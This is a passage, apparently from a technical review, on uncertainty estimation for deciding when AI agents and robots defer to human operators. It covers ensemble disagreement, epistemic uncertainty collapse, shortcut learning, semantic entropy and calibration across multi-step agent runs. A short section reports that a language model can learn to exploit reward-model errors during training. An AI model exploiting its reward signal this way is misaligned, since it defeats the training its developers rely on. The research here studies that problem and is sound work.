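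Many researchers test an uncertainty estimator by checking that its score falls as the training set grows, but a correct score would fail that test here. In a related construction with continuous outcomes, Young proves that adding familiar data even raises the mutual information slightly. In a simulation, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32.

The result also holds when outcomes are noisy. Suppose one compound grips on ice 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The total entropy is still 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is noise and 0.368 is mutual information. One observation on ice cuts the mutual information to 0.146. Ice in the training data also helps, but only if there is enough of it. If one example in 10,000 comes from ice, at least 0.092 nats remain after 7,800 examples, by Young's bound.

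### When every network learns the same compromise

Disagreement within an ensemble can fail to reveal this kind of ignorance. Suppose the manufacturer trains several networks on records from a large fleet, where half the robots have tires of one compound and half have the other. The records include what happened on ice, but not which tires each robot had. Log loss is then lowest for a network that predicts the fleet average, a 50 percent chance of gripping. If training works well, every network makes that prediction, and their disagreement is zero.

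Young's proof makes three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best forecast, and only one forecast is best.
- With enough training, every network approaches that forecast, whatever its starting weights.
- The measure of disagreement changes smoothly with the predictions and is zero when they are identical.

In an experiment with the 90 and 10 percent version, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. Their mutual information was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value was 0.368 throughout. The early figure was no more meaningful than the late one, because it came from the networks' starting weights, which training had not yet overridden.

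These assumptions suit models trained on a very large number of related tasks, including the kind of outcome they will later have to predict. An ordinary deep ensemble trained once on dry pavement does not meet them, because its training data includes no outcomes on ice that could make its networks' forecasts agree.

The failure is also specific to disagreement. Each network predicts 0.5, so the total entropy is at its maximum and a trigger based on it would call the operator. Because the networks agree, the uncertainty is classed as noise, although it comes from missing information about the robot. The prediction of 0.5 is exactly right if the task is to forecast for a random robot from the fleet, but wrong if the task is to forecast for this particular robot. An operator who can look up its tires could do much better.

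### When disagreement reflects the starting weights

Young's second result covers the opposite case, where many models fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, and the second, an ice sensor, always reads 0 in training. The sensor's weight does not affect the training error, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. If the designer draws the starting weights with standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is α² when the sensor reads 1. But if the designer's actual prior for the weight has standard deviation τ, the correct epistemic variance is τ².

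| Standard deviation of starting weights (α) | Ensemble variance | Correct variance (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the first ensemble would drive onto the ice and the other two would defer, although all three learned from the same data. Young tested the general formula on ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 examples. The measured variances differed from the formula's predictions by a median of 1.9 percent.

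In the linear case, the ensemble variance and the correct variance differ by the same factor, (α/τ)², for every input, so they rank inputs in the same order. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong for ranking. The danger is in setting the threshold, because familiar inputs have almost no variance at any α, and a designer who sees only familiar data cannot tell which threshold would flag the ice.

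The result also assumes noiseless data, training until the fit is perfect, and no penalty on large weights. Deep networks are not linear, and designers often stop training early or add a weight penalty. The penalty would shrink the unused weight towards zero and make the disagreement even smaller. Young places practical ensembles between the two results. Randomized priors address the second problem directly, because the designer chooses the scale of the fixed random networks to match the prior.

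### Confidence far from the data

Some networks become more confident as inputs get less familiar. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks covers only inputs that can grow without limit, but in experiments they found a similar problem within the valid range of pixel values. They multiplied images of random noise by a constant until a network gave one class a probability of 99.9 percent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the median constant was 8.1. After they clipped the multiplied images to valid pixel values, the network still gave 99.9 percent of them a top probability above 95 percent.

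An ensemble does not necessarily correct overconfidence far from the training data. Suppose five networks must choose between two actions, and each computes the gap between the two scores as a slope times the input x, with slopes from 0.8 to 1.2. At x = 1, near the data, the networks give the first action probabilities from 0.69 to 0.77. At x = 10, far from the data, all five give it more than 99.9 percent, so they disagree less than they did at x = 1. Disagreement would rise with distance only if some slopes had opposite signs.

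Hein and colleagues' remedy resembles outlier exposure but uses noise images, including some altered slightly to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the average top probability for the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
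| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The method works well on noise and on house numbers, but it doesn't change the average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images. This is a weakness for a delivery robot, whose dangerous inputs are more likely to resemble ordinary pavement than noise.

### Shortcuts that every member shares

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the designer meant the agent to learn, such as the right-hand side of a CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents misgeneralized in the same way across several random starts. They did not measure disagreement, but an ensemble of such agents would probably agree on running past the coin. Its members might still disagree about when to jump, which could trigger a call to the mentor for reasons unrelated to the real error.

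In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data did not determine whether color or shape mattered, but the training method consistently favored color.

More varied training can make an agent less reliant on a shortcut. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. But the designer has to know that the coin's position may change. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed throughout training. Their example is a scheduling assistant, trained before a pandemic, that learns to book restaurants instead of asking where its user would like to meet. Neither the training data nor the designer's tests reveal these unknown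 unknowns.

The agent can cause the change itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it learned to collect shields for protection. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem, because the agent then experienced levels without monsters.

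### Models trained to disagree

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that fit the training data and deferring when they disagree. Taken literally, this would make the robot defer on every new image, because some function that fits the training data will always recommend a different action. They acknowledge that requiring unanimity may be too cautious, and that weighting the functions makes the result depend heavily on the prior.

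A more practical approach is to train a few models to fit the same data in different ways. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão et al., 2023) describes two such methods. One penalizes models whose outputs respond to the same input features. The other, DivDis, gives one network several output heads and penalizes the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled new data.

Suppose two heads must recognize success in CoinRun, and the coin and the wall always appear together in the labelled data. If both heads detect the wall, their predictions always match, and the penalty on their mutual information is high. If the coin and the wall appear independently in the unlabelled images, one head can detect the coin and the other the wall. Both heads then still fit the labelled data, and their mutual information on the unlabelled images is zero. They disagree when a coin appears without the wall,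 which is when the agent should ask.

The designer needs new images in which the two features don't always appear together, but doesn't need to know the right answer for them. If the coin is always beside the wall in these images too, they can't train one head to follow the coin and another to follow the wall. There must also be enough heads for one to learn the intended rule. With only two, one might follow the wall and the other the background color, and the agent would then call the mentor about harmless changes and miss the coin.

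### Keeping more than one goal

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to the goal itself. Their agent, ACE, first learned in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 altered levels without rewards and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. Their algorithm compared these images with those from the original levels and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin.

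One version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. For the other version, a person chose the correct goal after seeing an example image for each, which gave the agent one bit of information. That version then trained for 100,000 steps in the altered levels, using its own estimate of the chosen goal as the reward. The table shows results on another 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
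|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat one that blindly moved right, so it probably picked up most of its coins by accident. The test used so many levels that chance differences between them cannot explain ACE's lead. But the standard agent had no extra practice in the altered levels, which may explain part of the gap. Even the best version missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is also proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues tested their own product in a single game.

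The question put to the person may be the most useful part for deference, because an operator can answer it once, before the agent acts, instead of being called at every misplaced coin. However, this requires unlabelled images from the new environment, and the right goal must be among the candidates. The experiment did not test whether disagreement between the two goals would also work as a trigger for deferring during play.

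### Richer representations

Trinh and colleagues recommend improving the agent's internal representation to include more than what affects the reward in training. Danesh and colleagues' results support this. In 15 of their 19 environments, reference triggers trained on the test conditions did better when their inputs included the raw observations than when they had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The observations therefore contained useful information that the agents' features had lost or made hard to extract.

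Keeping that information is not enough. Deep SVDD received the raw CoinRun images and still did little better than the action-based triggers. The images show the coin along with the background, the ground and the monsters, and nothing in unsupervised training makes a detector weight the coin more heavily than the rest. The reference trigger that did respond to the coin had learned the coin's importance from rewards in the altered levels. Without such rewards, a designer has to specify in advance which kinds of change matter, or accept calls about many that don't.

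## Do the estimates survive as networks grow?

The members of an ensemble often disagree less when the networks are larger, even on unfamiliar inputs. A designer might expect larger networks to recognize unfamiliar situations more reliably, because they usually learn richer representations. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this drop in disagreement epistemic uncertainty collapse. His explanation starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

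Suppose a manufacturer trains very many networks. On ice, each one is equally likely to assign a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 to gripping. The manufacturer sorts the networks into random groups, averages the predictions within each group and treats each group as a single ensemble member. The table gives the mutual information in nats.

| Networks per group | Disagreement between groups | Disagreement within groups |
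|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.495 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.606 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.632 |

The two columns always add up to the disagreement among all the networks. Kirsch proves that the values in the first column approach zero as the groups grow, because each group's average approaches the average over all possible networks. With a threshold of 0.1, a robot would call its operator if it compared groups of 4 but would drive onto the ice if it compared groups of 16.

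The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the total entropy stays at 0.693 nats and a trigger based on it would still fire. As with Young's fleet of robots, the ignorance now counts as noise. Alamri and colleagues add that whether disagreement counts as epistemic depends on what the designer deploys. If the designer will pick one member at random, disagreement adds to the expected loss, but if the designer deploys the average of all members, there is no uncertainty about which one will be used. In either case, disagreement within groups is useful for deciding when to defer, because it shows that the training data support opposite predictions.

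### Does a wide network average itself?

Each layer of a wide network adds up the outputs of many units. Kirsch's implicit ensembling hypothesis is that such a network behaves like an average of many narrower ones. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less as they got wider because each would already be an average over more networks.

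In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied a simple type of model in which the hidden features are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. They proved that an infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model if each member has more than enough weights to fit its data. No such proof covers ordinary deep networks, whose features change during training.

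Infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent can still disagree. Each network starts from a different random function, and training removes the differences only where there are data, so they remain elsewhere, as with the unused ice sensor. Kirsch also cites the theory of these networks, which he takes to imply that they all reach the same function whatever their starting weights, but that is true only if the designer also makes the starting outputs negligible.

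His experiments began with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which he regrouped in seven ways, ranging from 24 groups of one classifier to two groups of 12. (A caption calls them ResNet-50s, but the text and appendix describe the much smaller Wide-ResNet-28-1.) As the groups grew, their mutual information on photographs of house numbers fell, and its AUROC for distinguishing these from familiar photographs slowly fell too. The falling number of groups may partly explain both declines. The variance between two random groups is on average only half that among a very large number of groups, and the estimate from two groups is noisier, which can lower the AUROC.

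The second experiment tested width directly. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many.

| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
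| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

Detection improved slightly even though the gap between the two averages nearly halved. Disagreement fell faster on digits than on clothing, so the ratio of clothing scores to digit scores rose from about 6 to about 11. Disagreement levelled off well above zero at 32 times the original width.

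Kirsch then looked for the missing disagreement inside a single network, 64 times the original width. He trained ten masks that each kept a different subset of its weights. The ten subnetworks still classified digits well, and they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. But the training rewarded the masks for being different, so the experiment shows that a wide network contains diverse subnetworks, not that it normally averages them. The total entropy of the extracted ensemble was also worse at detecting clothing than the softmax entropy of the full network.

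Kirsch used a simpler method for large pretrained image classifiers. These networks average their features over the whole image before classifying it. He removed that step so that each of up to 49 or 256 regions gave its own prediction. Disagreement among the regions was sometimes better than the original network's entropy at picking out images to reject, and sometimes worse. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and accepts that they do not prove implicit ensembling.

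### Should a larger network be more uncertain?

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) argues that epistemic uncertainty should rise with network size, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. In the linear example with 99 observations, the epistemic variance was 0.01 with one coefficient, and it rises to 0.1 with ten uncorrelated inputs of the same average size, each with its own coefficient.

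In trained networks, mutual information usually did not rise with size. In ensembles of small networks on three image datasets, the larger of two neighboring sizes had the higher mutual information in only 0, 17 and 15 percent of comparisons. Dropout and evidential networks did no better. Fellaji and colleagues blame poor approximation of the posterior, because mutual information computed from the exact posterior should at least fall, on average, as data accumulate, and in some of their tests the estimated value did not fall.

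Their remedy, the conflictual loss, assigns each ensemble member a favorite class c and trains it to minimize

−Σ [ln p(y|x,θ) + λ ln p(c|x,θ)],

where the sum runs over the training examples. With λ = 0.05, this amounts to adding one fake example of class c for every 20 real ones. Members with different favorites disagree wherever the real data are too weak to overrule them. The larger network now had the higher uncertainty in at least 96 percent of comparisons. The table shows averages over all network and dataset sizes, with AUROCs for the two detection tasks.

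| | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, ordinary ensemble | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.102 |
| Mutual information, conflictual ensemble | 0.245 | 0.427 | 0.507 |
| Detecting unfamiliar images, ordinary | 0.883 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| Detecting unfamiliar images, conflictual | 0.862 | 0.782 | 0.742 |
| Detecting errors, ordinary | 0.934 | 0.826 | 0.748 |
| Detecting errors, conflictual | 0.932 | 0.782 | 0.741 |

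Uncertainty rose fivefold or more, but the ranking of errors got slightly or clearly worse on all three datasets. More data can't remove some of the new disagreement, because the penalty grows with the dataset, as the evidential regularizer does. If an image certainly shows a 7, the member that favors 7 gives it a probability of 1, while each of the other nine gives it 0.952 and gives 0.048 to its own favored class. Their mutual information stays at about 0.1 nats however large the dataset is. Satisfying the principle therefore doesn't guarantee a better trigger for deferral.

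The principle is debatable, since a larger network may generalize better and so warrant less uncertainty. The trend also depends on the method. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that epistemic uncertainty rose with size in one family of image classifiers when they used a variational method, but not when they used dropout. Uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers. Collapse can also occur in networks of standard size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that such networks, trained separately, made nearly identical predictions, even under a shift that increased their errors.

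### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Suppose the manufacturer chose a threshold of 0.15 nats for the narrowest of Kirsch's digit networks. The average clothing picture scores 0.228 and triggers a call. After an upgrade to the widest networks, it scores 0.110 and no longer triggers one, even though the AUROC has gone up. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can rise while the scores fall below the threshold.

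The manufacturer might even welcome the result, because the robots would call their operators less often and seem more competent. As with evidential networks, the safeguard is to reset the threshold on familiar data whenever the network changes. At a width of 128, a threshold of 0.05 is still well above the average uncertainty for digits and below the average for clothing pictures.

Scores from language models show the same problem. Grünefeld and colleagues' gradient-based score has an unknown scale that differs from model to model. The scale doesn't affect how answers from one model are ranked, but it does affect comparisons between models. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on scores from three language models to predict whether an answer was correct, and it did no better than chance on a fourth. Correcting for the size of the models' weights did not help, and the relation between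 score and correctness sometimes reversed. A designer who replaces one language model with another may therefore need to check whether higher scores indicate correct or incorrect answers, as well as checking the threshold.

### Are larger models better calibrated?

Kirsch cites work such as *Plex*, by Tran and colleagues (2022), as evidence that uncertainty estimates generally improve as models grow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) provide newer evidence in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, which tested the probabilities that 45 public language models gave to the next token (a short piece of text). A simple correction to the top probability reduced log loss by less than 0.05 percent in every model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the reduction fell from 0.022 percent with half a billion parameters to 0.001 percent with 72 billion. In the Pythia family, however, the reduction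 was greatest for the largest model.

But as the share-price example showed, a model can be calibrated without being able to detect gaps in what it has learned. A language model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency has learned almost nothing, yet it is perfectly calibrated.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also measured disagreement. They divided the avoidable loss of an average ensemble member into two parts. Pooling the members' predictions removes the first part, which reflects their disagreement. The second part remains after pooling and includes every error the members share. In the public models, each tenfold increase in size cut disagreement by about 24 to 37 percent and the remaining loss by about 42 to 53 percent.

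So disagreement can shrink while accounting for a larger share of what the models don't know. Suppose it accounts for 10 of 100 units of avoidable loss. Based on the trends for the Qwen models, making the models a thousand times larger would reduce disagreement to 4.4 units and the remainder from 90 to 13.4, raising disagreement's share from 10 to 25 percent.

The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows how much of a language model's loss is unavoidable. As the public models grew, though, disagreement also became better than a single model's entropy at ranking passages by avoidable loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that loss using a larger reference model, so their estimate misses any error the reference shared with the ensemble. Shared errors are more likely for the Qwen and Delphi models because the reference came from the same family. Disagreement could be several times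 higher on specialized material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary text, and a trigger for deferral would need such a difference.

### When training several copies costs too much

Most designers cannot afford to pretrain a large model five times for an ensemble, but they can train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to a frozen model. The designer trains a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix and adds their product to the original d × d weight matrix. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, this requires training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters on the same model from different random starts. Bayesian versions put a posterior on the adapter's weights, either with a Laplace approximation after training or by learning variances during training, as the 2024 method BLoB does.

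All these methods leave the pretrained model fixed, so the adapters can share its mistakes, much like ensemble members that share layers. If the fine-tuning data contain no ice, fine-tuning doesn't train any adapter to correct a mistake about ice.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost of a shared history with small models that predict text one character at a time. They trained one model for a while, then continued from it several times with the remaining data in different orders. If s is the shared fraction of the training, the fraction of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate training, was about

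0.857 · s^0.445.

Models that share the first 10 percent of their training disagree about 31 percent less than models trained separately, and models that share half disagree 63 percent less. Adapters that branched off after 62.5 percent of the training had a quarter to a half of the disagreement of full copies that branched at the same point. By the formula, that leaves roughly 8 to 15 percent of what separate training would give. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that other researchers found good diversity in LoRA ensembles for classification, but compared them with full models that also shared their pretraining.

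Like uncertainty from dropout with a fixed rate, uncertainty estimated from adapters may not shrink with more training data. Rosso and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to adapters on the language model Phi-2, and the uncertainty stayed flat however much of the fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that there was too little fine-tuning data to matter after such extensive pretraining.

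An early test of whether separate pretraining helps used reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that using an ensemble of reward models reduced this exploitation, and that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither type of ensemble eliminated the problem, because all members shared some errors.

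### Do models from different makers fail together?

An agent could instead consult models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of them often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so choosing more accurate models may also mean choosing ones that make more similar mistakes.

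*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters with that correlation removes only 15 percent of the error variance. At a correlation of 0.2, typical of people according to the same paper, it would remove 53 percent. But errors can also be highly correlated without shared misconceptions. If the error is the difference between the forecast and what happened, two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads will make the same error on every toss.

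Multiple-choice questions avoid that ambiguity because the right answer is fixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Such a group may still be useful for deciding when to defer. The majority was wrong on 15.7 percent of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 percent. A rule that defers whenever any model dissents would therefore catch about 90 percent of the majority's errors. It might also defer on a large share of the questions the majority gets right, and an agent with only two or three advisers would have far fewer dissenters.

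### How large were the models?

The evidence for collapse comes mostly from small networks. Some sizes in the table follow from the widths of the layers.

| Finding | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|
| Regrouped ensembles disagree less (Kirsch) | about 0.4 million |
| Wider digit networks disagree less (Kirsch) | about 40 million |
| Conflictual loss raises uncertainty with size (Fellaji and colleagues) | about 4 million |
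| The trend with size depends on the method (Rosso and colleagues) | 60 million in the classifiers where it rose |
| Shared training reduces disagreement (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | about 170 million |
| Disagreement falls slowly in language models (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | at least 1 billion |
| Adapter uncertainty stays flat (Rosso and colleagues) | 2.7 billion |
| Next-token probabilities need little correction (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | 72 billion |
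| Forecasting errors correlate (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | undisclosed (GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini) |

Only the last row concerns leading commercial models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. That study compared forecasts but did not test a trigger for deferral. None of these experiments trained a frontier model several times from scratch, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call for larger ensembles with separately trained members to check their scaling law. A designer who applies that law to a frontier agent is extrapolating, and would need to measure both the ranking and the threshold on that agent's tasks.

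## Can these estimates trigger deference in language-model agents?

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a short text, such as a tool command or a message to a user. Other software acts on this text, and the result is added to the model's input for the next turn. Most of these agents run on one very large model, so there is no second network to compare its outputs with. Bayesian adapters add some variation, but they share the underlying model's mistakes. Designers have therefore mostly looked for signs of uncertainty in the outputs and activations of a single model.

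Suppose the delivery company also runs a language-model customer-service agent that can look up orders, reschedule deliveries and pay refunds. The agent should pass a request to a human employee when it lacks the knowledge to handle the request.

### Four signals from one model

The model gives every token it writes a probability, so token probabilities cost almost nothing to use. If p_i is the probability of the i-th of L tokens, a designer can add up the negative logarithms or average them:

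u_sum = −Σ ln p_i, u_mean = −(1/L) Σ ln p_i.

The sum grows with length. It is 0.21 for two tokens that each have a probability of 0.9, and 2.11 for twenty. The average, whose exponential is the perplexity, removes this effect but can hide an improbable token. Suppose a refund command has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one, the first digit of the amount, has 0.3. The average is 0.07, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.93.

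Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures variation in meaning instead of wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, drawing each answer at random from its token probabilities.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, usually with a second model that judges whether each answer implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the designer samples ten answers.

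| Answers (number of samples) | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" (4), "On Tuesday" (3), "It arrives on Tuesday" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| "Tuesday" (5), "Wednesday" (3), "Friday" (2) | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The wording varies about equally in both rows, but only the second row indicates uncertainty about the day. Lin and colleagues point out that grouping is harder for actions, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. For example, two refund commands may differ by a single digit but have different effects.

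Stated confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. In a variant, the designer asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to the token "True". The basic version works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the estimate is also a model output, and only training ties it to the facts. Lin and colleagues cite an early finding that tuning a model on human feedback can make such estimates more overconfident.

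A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The designer trains it on answers labelled right or wrong, much as *SAFE* trained a failure detector on the features of a robot's policy. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that probes can separate questions nobody could answer from questions a larger model can answer, a distinction that the output probabilities alone do not reveal. However, a probe can use only what the activations contain, which was the problem with the misplaced coin. Researchers have also rarely tested whether probes can predict if an agent's actions are correct.

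A designer's choice of uncertainty estimate also depends on what the model's provider makes available. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most leading commercial models do not consistently provide token probabilities. These models usually do not expose their activations either, which leaves designers with stated confidence and repeated sampling.

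### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Repeated samples from one model can be used to estimate how widely it spreads its probability across answers, but not whether its likely answers are correct. Suppose the company changed its refund period from 30 days to 14 after the model's training, and the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.97. If we draw ten samples, there is about a 74 percent chance that all of them will be "30 days", in which case the semantic entropy is zero. Drawing a hundred samples would estimate the 0.97 more precisely without revealing the mistake.

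*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines cases where one model's samples agree with each other. In these cases, the model's answers differed more from those of other models when they were wrong than when they were right. Checking against a second model can therefore help detect some errors that self-consistency misses, but correlated errors, which occur even between models from different makers, limit how many it can catch.

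### Ignorance, noise or an unclear request

In each of the following cases, suppose the samples split evenly between two answers, so the semantic entropy is 0.693 nats.

| Request | Why the answers vary | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| "Which depot handles my street?" | The model does not know | Look it up or defer |
| "Pick one of the two free gifts for me" | Either gift is fine | Choose one |
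| "Send it to my office" (the customer has two) | The request is unclear | Ask the customer |

The entropy decomposition cannot separate these cases when there is only one model. Lin and colleagues explain that the mutual information is then zero, so all the uncertainty counts as noise.

One partial solution is to replace the set of models with a set of clarified requests. The designer has a model write several more specific versions of the request, such as "send it to my Leeds office" and "send it to my York office", and samples answers to each. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the entropy within versions is 0 and all 0.693 nats come from the unclear request. Rewording the depot question would not help, because the answers would still vary within each version.

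Sampling several answers at every turn is slow and compute-intensive, so Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to separate the sources of uncertainty by prompting alone. At each step, the model outputs a confidence score for its proposed action and a separate score for how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or more, the agent asks for clarification.

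Matsnev tested five models on ALFWorld's household chores and on a simulated web shop, after removing details from half the tasks. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's questions that were necessary) and recall (the share of unclear requests it caught). F1 averaged 0.68 on the household tasks, 73 percent higher than with a single confidence score, and about 0.46 on the shopping tasks.

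These averages are less impressive than they look, because if half the requests are unclear, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). Precision and recall are more informative separately. On the household tasks, 94 percent of GPT-5.1's questions were necessary and it caught 48 percent of the unclear requests, so it was far more selective than an agent that always asks. In the shop, only 27 percent of its questions were necessary and it caught 11 percent of the unclear requests.

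Which threshold worked also depended on the model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1 caught only 4 percent of the unclear requests, while DeepSeek-v3.2 still caught more than 90 percent.

As in the bollard problem, an agent can have several good actions even when the request is clear. For example, it could look up the order before or after greeting the customer. Such choices arise at nearly every turn, and Oh and colleagues list telling them apart from ignorance as an open problem.

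### Good calibration can hide bad groups

Suppose an agent states 80 percent confidence in each of 200 answers and gets 160 right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. It got 95 of 100 questions about ordinary deliveries right, but only 65 of 100 about customs rules. A trigger that defers when stated confidence is below 75 percent would accept all 200 answers. A designer who knew about the two groups could have the agent defer on the customs questions, which would remove 35 of the 40 errors.

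Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, developed a way to estimate this hidden variation, called the grouping loss. Under squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true success rate among answers with the same stated confidence, which is 0.15² = 0.0225 in the example. They found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions, and it decreased with model size and with instruction tuning (training to follow instructions).

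This decrease is an improvement, unlike the shrinking disagreement in the previous section. Grouping loss is an error in the confidence score, so when it is smaller, cases with the same score have more similar risks.

Melo and colleagues also used their estimates to decide which answers to pass to a stronger model. They deferred an answer when acting on its stated confidence was likely to lead to a poor decision, and they report higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods. The method can identify the customs questions as a group only if the designer has labelled examples that include them. They also tested the method on single answers, whereas an agent's errors can build on one another.

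### Why calibrated steps need not make a calibrated run

Suppose a customer wants a delivery on "3/4", and the agent has to enter the date in both the warehouse's system and the robots' schedule. Each is equally likely to read the day first or the month first. The agent always puts the day first and states 50 percent confidence in each entry, which is perfectly calibrated. The delivery succeeds only if both entries are right.

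| How the two systems are related | Both entries right | Product of the two confidences |
|---|---|---|
| They always use the same format | 50% | 25% |
| Their formats are unrelated | 25% | 25% |
| They always use opposite formats | 0% | 25% |

A trigger that defers when the product falls below 20 percent would let the agent continue in all three cases, although it is certain to fail in the last one. Lin and colleagues, whose proof uses a similar pair of steps, show that a correct calculation must use the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first one did, rather than the second step's overall chance of success. With opposite formats, the conditional chance is zero.

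Multiplication also assumes that the agent cannot repair a failed step. A designer could avoid this assumption by counting a step as successful whenever the run can still succeed after it. But nobody can observe during the run whether it can still succeed, and estimating this is the original problem.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, where a built-in planner can check whether an action has moved the agent further from its goal. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made 512 runs of up to 50 steps. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49 percent chance of getting that far without a wrong step, but the actual figure was 62 percent. Over 50 steps, the calculated chance was 14 percent and the actual figure was 27 percent. Wrong steps therefore tended to cluster in the same runs.

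Here the dependence makes the product too low, but overconfidence about single steps raises it and can easily have the larger effect. If an agent states 95 percent confidence in each of four steps that succeed independently 80 percent of the time, the product is 81 percent, but the true chance that all four succeed is 41 percent. In chains of four unrelated mathematics and trivia questions, Lin and colleagues found average calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

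### Is stated confidence better than counting steps?

An agent can also state how confident it is that the whole run will succeed. Lin and colleagues asked the agent for this forecast after every step and compared it with a simple baseline, a statistical model that predicts success from the step number alone. The table shows the results for two open models in ALFWorld.

| Forecast | Qwen3.5-9B: AUROC | Qwen3.5-9B: calibration error | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B: calibration error |
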